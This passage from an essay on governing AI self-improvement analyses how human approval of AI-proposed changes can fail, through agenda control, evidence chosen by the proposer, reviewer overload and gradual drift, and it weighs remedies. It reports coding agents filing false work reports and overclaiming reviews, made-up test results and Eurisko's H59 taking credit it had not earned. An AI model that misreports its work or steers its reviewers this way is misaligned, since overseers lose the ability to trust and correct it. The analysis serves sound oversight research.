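Ginns and colleagues reject a moratorium because it would work only if every leading developer in every major country agreed to it and others could verify their compliance. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, however, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, which only partly answers the objection. The bill has not become law.

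Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. People who tried to evade the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

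The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to the magazine Reason. Under the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. The trade publication MeriTalk instead describes the bill as prohibiting systems that have such capabilities. A developer whose model unexpectedly acquires one could repair the model under a removal rule, but might not be able to under a prohibition.

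Of these proposals, the bill depends least on how a system changes. It regulates building and deployment according to what the finished system can do, regardless of whether a person or the system itself proposed the capability. But the first definition also covers a system that people could "easily" modify to reach the human level, so an agent that can add to its own abilities might qualify even if its present abilities were modest.

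Reason argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise AI already in use. The objection is serious because current models already match experts at many kinds of work, and the summary does not specify how many tasks make a "broad range". That month, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the process instead of the result, so its drafters would have to decide where routine development ends and recursive self-improvement begins.

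## What human approval of proposals can and cannot secure

Most of the milder proposals for governing self-improvement rely on a person who can refuse a change. In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, agreed that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recount in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The case for such a rule has five premises:

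1. Every important change reaches the reviewer.
2. The proposal describes the change truly.
3. The reviewer can judge the change without relying on the proposer's evidence.
4. Refusing is practical.
5. A series of acceptable changes has an acceptable result.

If all five are true, a system that needs approval for every change will not end up in a state that its reviewer finds unacceptable. Any one of them can be false while the others are true.

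### Changes the reviewer never sees

Some changes get no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (requests that a project accept a set of code changes) that AI agents made to popular projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and people took part in reviewing about 16%. But in projects with requests from both agents and human developers, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore has more to do with the projects than with reviewers treating agents' requests differently.

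An organisation can close this gap with software that installs nothing without a recorded approval. The system must not be able to edit that software, for the reason Lenat discovered with Eurisko. Someone also has to decide what counts as a change. For example, a hyperagent's saved notes shaped its next version, but few reviewers would want to approve every note.

Even with a perfect approval gate, the reviewer sees only the changes the system proposes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed how much power this gives the proposer. In their example, local officials, such as those of American school districts, propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents vote no, a fallback budget applies.

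Suppose the expense agent may pay 2 kinds of claim without a human check. The head of accounts would like it to pay 5 kinds, and she dislikes too many as much as too few. The agent's score keeps rising until it pays 10. If it proposes 8, the result is 3 away from her ideal, and so is the present state. She has no reason to refuse, and the model assumes that she approves in a tie. An offer of 7 would leave her strictly better off than before. When the present state is below her ideal, the most she will approve is

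*highest acceptable proposal = 2 × reviewer's ideal − present state*

The agent could get only 6 kinds if it already paid 4, but all 10 if it paid none. A bad starting point therefore strengthens the proposer, a result Romer and Rosenthal called "seemingly perverse".

In this model, the head of accounts knows exactly what she is approving, the agent knows what she will accept, and neither lies. The result requires only that their aims differ and that the agent controls what comes to a vote. The agent doesn't need to plan this outcome, because a system that learned from its record of approvals and refusals could arrive at 8 by trial and error. If its score peaked at 5, it would propose 5, so the problem is no larger than the difference between their aims.

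The result changes if the reviewer can amend the proposal or ask for alternatives. If the head of accounts can amend it, she changes 8 to 5. If she can only ask for more options and the agent offers 6, 7 and 8, she takes 6. A proposer that is unsure what the reviewer will refuse may prefer to offer a choice. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) found conditions under which the proposer does best by offering every option between the present state and its own ideal, because a single ambitious proposal risks refusal. The reviewer then often gets exactly what she wants. But the proposer offers less choice when it thinks the reviewer probably shares its aims, so a reviewer known for saying yes can expect fewer options.

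A reviewer might also reject a proposal and wait for a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) sets out an argument from price bargaining that a seller who cannot commit to a price has to keep lowering it. The comparison is imperfect because every buyer wants a lower price, whereas a reviewer may want something between the extremes.

Asking for alternatives helps only if the reviewer knows what is missing. If the agent has overlooked its exchange-rate errors, a request for alternatives to its two-page receipt tool will probably produce more tools for two-page receipts. A rival system might notice what the agent missed. Rivals would also lower their proposals to beat each other, from 8 to 7 to 6 to 5, if each gained from having its own chosen. Two copies of one model that both scored highest at 10 would have no such reason to go lower and could both propose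 8. Romer and Rosenthal left open how much power the proposer would keep under competition.

### Proposals that misdescribe the change

Agents often misreport their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and finds at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, an agent said it had repaired a database, but its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out when they restarted the server and got the same errors.

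Agents that review work also overstate how much they have checked, which matters if a human reviewer delegates the reading to them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

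*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, finding a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. Projects accepted 28% of the mismatched requests and 80% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, or they may have rejected the requests because the work was unfinished.

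The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score that compares a description with the amount of code changed, the file types and the task type. The score can detect a claim to have added tests when no test file changed, but not a false claim that a repair works. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and found that 69% overstated the success of the work. A reviewer can therefore usually trust a proposal's description of which parts it changes, but has much more reason to doubt its claim that the change works.

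Automatic checks can catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's actions. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, while the same model with a one-line instruction scored about 80%. Such a detector needs records that the agent could not have altered or invented, unlike the made-up test results that misled the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also checks only what has already happened, so it cannot catch an honest but mistaken prediction of what a proposed change will do.

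### Evidence chosen by the proposer

A truthful proposer can still mislead by choosing the test. Suppose the expense agent builds 100 tools, 30 of them useful, and the head of accounts approves any tool that is at least 50% likely to be useful. A strict test would pass only the 30 useful tools. The agent instead chooses a looser test that also passes 30 of the 70 useless ones. A tool that passes is exactly 50% likely to be useful, so she approves all 60. She knows how the test works and every result is true, but half of the tools she approves are useless. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, add evidence of this kind to the agenda-setter model. They find that such evidence gives the proposer even more power when the two sides' aims are likely to differ enough.

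Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was simulated and its error rate was high, so the size of the effect in hospitals may be quite different.

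Training does not seem to remove the bias. NEJM Clinician reports on a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a chatbot whose advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose chatbot gave sound advice.

People who review code have similar trouble when nothing visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a check, and sometimes passed the checks despite a defect. Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check failed, but when defective code passed the checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. This is a problem for human approval because a self-improving system normally submits only changes that have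 passed its tests.

Plans are harder to judge than finished code. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' opinions of research ideas before and after someone had carried them out. They assigned 43 researchers at random to ideas from human experts or from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work. These are the experts' average ratings for effectiveness, out of 10:

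| Source of the idea | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human experts | 4.8 | 4.8 |

A reviewer who approved plans on paper would have favoured the AI's ideas, which turned out no better than the other group's and possibly worse. The final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the AI's ratings fell much further, and chance is unlikely to explain that. The model is old, and a newer one might propose better ideas, but it might also write more persuasive ones.

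Giving the reviewer an AI assistant provides limited help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems in code, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Such a pair may still do better than the person alone, so the combination is still worth testing.

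The reviewer's best response is to obtain evidence not chosen by the proposer. The head of accounts could keep a set of claims that her staff had checked by hand and run every proposed tool on them. It also helps to examine the work behind the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent never fully completed a task when people based their feedback only on its visible output. It began to make progress once the feedback drew on the code.

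Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test the reviewers too. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, work that depends on it would stop until they could. They would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably, so an audit would omit some of the most important questions. But it would expose a reviewer who had approved a change without understanding it.

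### When refusing costs too much

A system can make more proposals than anyone can consider. A developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complained that AI had multiplied the amount of code while the number of reviewers stayed the same. Each review may also take longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code.

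MedRSI produced 118 candidate tools in about 108 hours. The experts who judged the finished projects for Si and colleagues spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review. At that rate, reviewing 118 tools would take 103 hours, so one reviewer would have to work almost around the clock to keep up. If human approval came after the automatic tests, reviewing the 16 tools that passed MedRSI's trials would take only 14 hours. But most tools would then be rejected without human review, and the reviewer would depend on the tests to have rejected the right ones.

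Another remedy is to limit the number of proposals. In Lupia's (1992) model, voters who know little about a proposal can learn from endorsements by credible sources and from the cost of getting it onto the ballot. If that cost is high, someone must think the proposal worth the money. An agent can write proposals with almost no effort, which removes that signal, but a limit of five a month would restore some of it by forcing the agent to choose.

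Refusal can also be impractical because standing still is too harmful. In the agenda-setter example, the head of accounts approved 8 because a refusal would have left her at 2. If a rival office is improving quickly, staying at 2 may seem as bad as 0, and she will then accept 10, even if that proposal is no better than it was before. Reviewers at an AI company in a race are in much the same position, since they compare each change with falling behind as well as with the present system.

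Deadlines give the proposer a similar advantage. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) studied groups that vote on one proposal after another. The proposer had the most power when there were several rounds and a fixed end, and much less when the group could reconsider indefinitely. They conclude that a shrewd proposer should invent excuses for a deadline.

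The fallback after a refusal matters more than the formal right to refuse. Romer and Rosenthal discussed a plan to make American agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years. They suspected it would strengthen the agencies, because overworked committees would approve too much rather than let an essential service close. A rule that shut down the expense agent unless someone approved its next version would have the same defect. Keeping the last approved version running is safer, because refusing then means losing only the proposed improvement.

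### Whether acceptable steps can lead somewhere unacceptable

People often worry that a system could lead its reviewer, one small step at a time, to a result she would never have approved at the outset. This cannot happen to a reviewer with consistent preferences and full information. Let V(s) be how good she considers a state *s*, all things considered. If she approves only changes that she considers at least as good as staying put, then

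*V(start) ≤ V(after change 1) ≤ V(after change 2) ≤ … ≤ V(end)*

and the end cannot be worse than the start. Small steps may even work against the proposer. In the earlier example, the agent could go from 2 to 8 in one proposal. If it went from 2 to 4 and then from 4 to 6, it would be stuck at 6, because the head of accounts would refuse anything further from 5.

The proof assumes that nothing deteriorates between approvals and that she knows what each change will make possible or prevent later. Its guarantee is also weak, since an end no worse than the start can still be far from what she wanted. But it shows that gradual change causes drift only if something else also goes wrong.

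She may approve changes that have a cost she does not notice. Suppose each change to the expense agent saves $100 a month in staff time, which she can see, and adds $130 a month in claims that the agent should have refused. Wrong payments normally vary by about $1,000 from month to month, so she can't detect an extra $130. Each change loses the office $30 a month, although it looks to her like a gain of $100. After 40 changes, the apparent gain is $4,000 a month and the hidden cost is $5,200, so the office is $1,200 a month worse off.

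Only a comparison with the original would reveal this, as with the FDA's intensive-care alarm. After 16 changes, the extra wrong payments exceed $2,000, twice the normal variation, but the net loss is still only $480 a month.

Shifting standards can have the same effect even if the reviewer sees everything. Suppose the head of accounts always wants the agent to handle one more kind of claim than it does now. When it handles 2, her ideal is 3 and she will accept 4. Once it handles 4, her ideal is 5 and she will accept 6, and two more approvals take the agent to 10. The agent started 1 below her original ideal and is now 7 above it. Reviewers can also become less attentive. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said they stopped paying attention after seeing the system do a good job.

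A group can end up worse off with stable preferences and full information. Ali and colleagues give an example with three voters and four policies, which works equally well for three reviewers and four versions of an agent:

| Reviewer | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Original | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| IT | Version 2 | Version 1 | Original | Version 3 |
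| Audit | Version 1 | Original | Version 3 | Version 2 |

IT and Audit vote to replace the original with Version 1. Accounts and IT then vote to replace Version 1 with Version 2, and Accounts and Audit vote to replace Version 2 with Version 3. Each change passes by two votes to one, yet all three reviewers prefer the original to Version 3.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that when policies vary in several respects and majority preferences form a cycle like this, a series of votes can lead to any outcome, even one that is worse for every voter. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* explains the result.

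The voters in McKelvey's model did not look ahead, but Ali and colleagues show that foresight often doesn't protect voters when the proposer can adapt each proposal to the last vote. Suppose there are three rounds and the reviewers foresee everything. If they refused Version 1, the proposer could still use the remaining two rounds to replace the original with Version 2. Approving Version 1 would lead to Version 3, which a majority prefers to Version 2, so the majority approves it.

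Two things make this less alarming. Feld, Grofman and Miller found that votes move towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it, so a plausible series of proposals will probably end somewhere moderate. A group can also change its rules. If every reviewer has a veto, all three must accept each step, and the single-reviewer proof applies to each reviewer. But vetoes also make useful changes harder to pass. A less restrictive safeguard is a final vote between the latest version and the original, which Version 3 would lose three to none.

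### Which remedy repairs which premise

Approval fails in different ways, so a remedy that works well against one failure may do nothing about another.

| Remedy | What it mainly secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protected components | Changes reach the reviewer | Options that nobody proposes |
| Rival proposals | The reviewer sees alternatives | Gaps that all the proposers miss |
| Outside evaluators | Descriptions are true, and the evidence is independent | Blind spots that the evaluators share with the system |
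| Delayed adoption | The reviewer sees evidence from new cases | Harm that takes longer to appear than the delay |
| Limits on total change | Hidden costs cannot grow without bound, and proposals stay few | Useful changes beyond the limit |
| Review of the whole sequence | Small costs become visible together | Costs that nobody measures |
| Rollback | Refusal remains possible after adoption | Harm already done |

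Outside evaluators can fix more of the premises at once than any other remedy, but only if they see the system's records and choose their own tests. An evaluator who reads only the system's report has the same problem as the reviewer. If the evaluator is another AI agent, the findings of Smyth and colleagues are a good reason to check which files it opened.

Delay is useful when new evidence arrives in the meantime, as it did in MedRSI's trials on further patients. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal to make AI companies wait before using a new model for AI research, along with a cap on the computing power for such research. Waiting alone would not reveal the extra $130 a month in the expense example, because the monthly variation would still hide it.

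A limit on total change can contain the hidden cost even if nobody notices it. If the office allowed ten changes between full reviews, the cost could reach at most $1,300 a month before someone compared the agent with the original. The number of changes is a crude measure, because one change to the part of the agent that proposes changes may matter more than fifty new tools. Limiting how far the agent's decisions can differ from the original's would be better, but it would also block corrections the office wants.

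Rollback works best together with review of the whole sequence of changes. If reviewers find that something has gone wrong, rollback makes it easier to act on what they found. It also lets them approve a promising change without being certain about it, provided that any harm would be reversible. Restoring an earlier version of the agent may not recover lost money or undo a leak of private data.

All of these safeguards need some components that the system cannot edit. If it can change its logs, the stored copy of the original or the software that enforces a delay, it can defeat the other safeguards even if nobody intended it to, much as Eurisko's H59 credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries. Protecting these components should therefore come first, even though it doesn't improve anyone's judgment.

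Someone also has to look for problems that the system never raises. In the expense office, an auditor could pick fifty paid claims at random each month and recalculate them by hand. If the exchange-rate error were common, the auditor would soon find it, whether or not the agent had proposed a fix.
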